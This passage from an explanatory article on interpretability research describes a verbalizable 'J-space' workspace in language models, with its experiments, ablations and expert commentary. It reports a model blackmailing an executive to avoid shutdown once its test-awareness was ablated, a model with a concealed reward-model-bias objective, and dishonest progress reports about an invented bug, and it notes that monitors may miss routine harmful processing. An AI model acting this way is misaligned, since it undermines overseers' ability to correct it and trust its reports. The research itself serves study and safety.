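The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the first experiment and typically 10% to 15% in the second, yet it had most of the effect. The rest of the representation worked almost entirely by changing what was in the J-space at later layers. This is close to what Krakauer and colleagues call screening off, because for these tasks, knowing the rest of a concept's representation adds little once you know its J-space part.

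Other tasks don't depend on the J-space in this way. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space as the model read a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

In the study of line breaks, no character count appears in the lens while the model is only deciding where to end a line, and changing number words there doesn't move the break. When the model is asked how long the line is, the count appears, and the same change alters its answer from 46 to 65. The model therefore seems to hold the same quantity in one form for routine use and in another for reporting.

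The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and judging sentiment hardly changed. Performance on math problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text could then hold the intermediate results.

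### How well the rule holds

The results suggest that, in general, a concept has to enter the J-space before the model can report it or use it flexibly, but not before the model can use it in routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore predicted that if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say different things when interrupted should also change its behavior when it isn't interrupted.

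Researchers stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on ethical principles. They then tested it on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though nobody asked it to reflect during the test. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but didn't change the score of the model without the extra training. In a second test, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

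This is good evidence for the rule, because researchers would have had little reason to expect the result without the rule. Other findings are weaker. The researchers exchanged concepts in 16 kinds of question, such as the capital, language or continent of a country. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. The exchange worked best for countries and worst for number words. Some exchanges may have failed because the lens has directions only for single tokens, and many concepts have no single-token name.

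The distinction between flexible and routine tasks is a more serious weakness. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space, and they suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one that doesn't use it. Under that definition, no experiment could contradict the rule. The distinction needs a separate criterion that classifies tasks before anyone tests them.

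Anthropic also invited outside comments. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but question parts of the comparison with the brain. Information enters the human workspace suddenly and completely, and they saw no proof in the first version of the study that the same happens in the model. People can also hold only three or four items in working memory, while the model has 25 active directions.

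Gurnee and colleagues responded with further experiments, including one in which they gave the model a blend of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the activation mostly settled on one country. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at once. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this suggests a limited capacity, but think it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones. They also note that the brain keeps its workspace active through loops between regions, and that a transformer largely lacks such loops. These objections matter more for claims about consciousness than for explaining how the model answers a question.

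The main study used Anthropic's own models, so outsiders could not repeat it directly. But Nanda's part of the commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Another look at the hidden objective

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model with the concealed interest in reward-model biases. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" were often among the lens's top 25 words, even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens, an older tool that applies the output matrix directly to the activation vector, showed neither word even for the model with the hidden objective.

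This was an easier test than the original audit because the researchers already knew the objective and chose which two words to count. An auditor would have seen those words among ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat", and might not have realised they mattered. The result shows that the objective leaves a readable trace, but it doesn't show how often an auditor would find it.

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for words suggesting that the scenario was artificial. After that, the model said 3% of the time that it was in a test, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials, up from none. The lens had therefore revealed one reason for the model's good behaviour, though the model still refused in most trials.

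Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to detect misbehaviour. If routine processing bypasses the J-space, harmful behaviour that has become routine for a model might bypass it too.

### Did the researchers start from the top or the bottom?

The study started top-down, with a property of the whole system, the ability to report information, and a theory about what that property requires. But the researchers calculated the directions from how activations affect the model's output through all the later layers. For reading vectors, they would have collected contrasting examples for each concept instead.

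They then examined the components and found that MLP layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and that some attention heads specialise in copying J-space directions from one position to another. When they ablated the most specialised 1% of heads in the relevant layers, the model reported a concept they had planted in its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Ablating the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate.

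In the first layers where the J-space becomes active, MLPs amplify the autoencoder features most closely aligned with that space even more strongly than they amplify the lens's own directions. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that such features may match the model's real workspace better than single words do.

The J-space is therefore a good candidate for a higher-level regularity, and researchers needed access to the model's internal computations to find and test it. But the account is far from a reconstruction. It covers only some tasks, treats the workspace as a collection of separate words without showing how the model relates them, and doesn't identify the mechanism that selects which concepts enter it.
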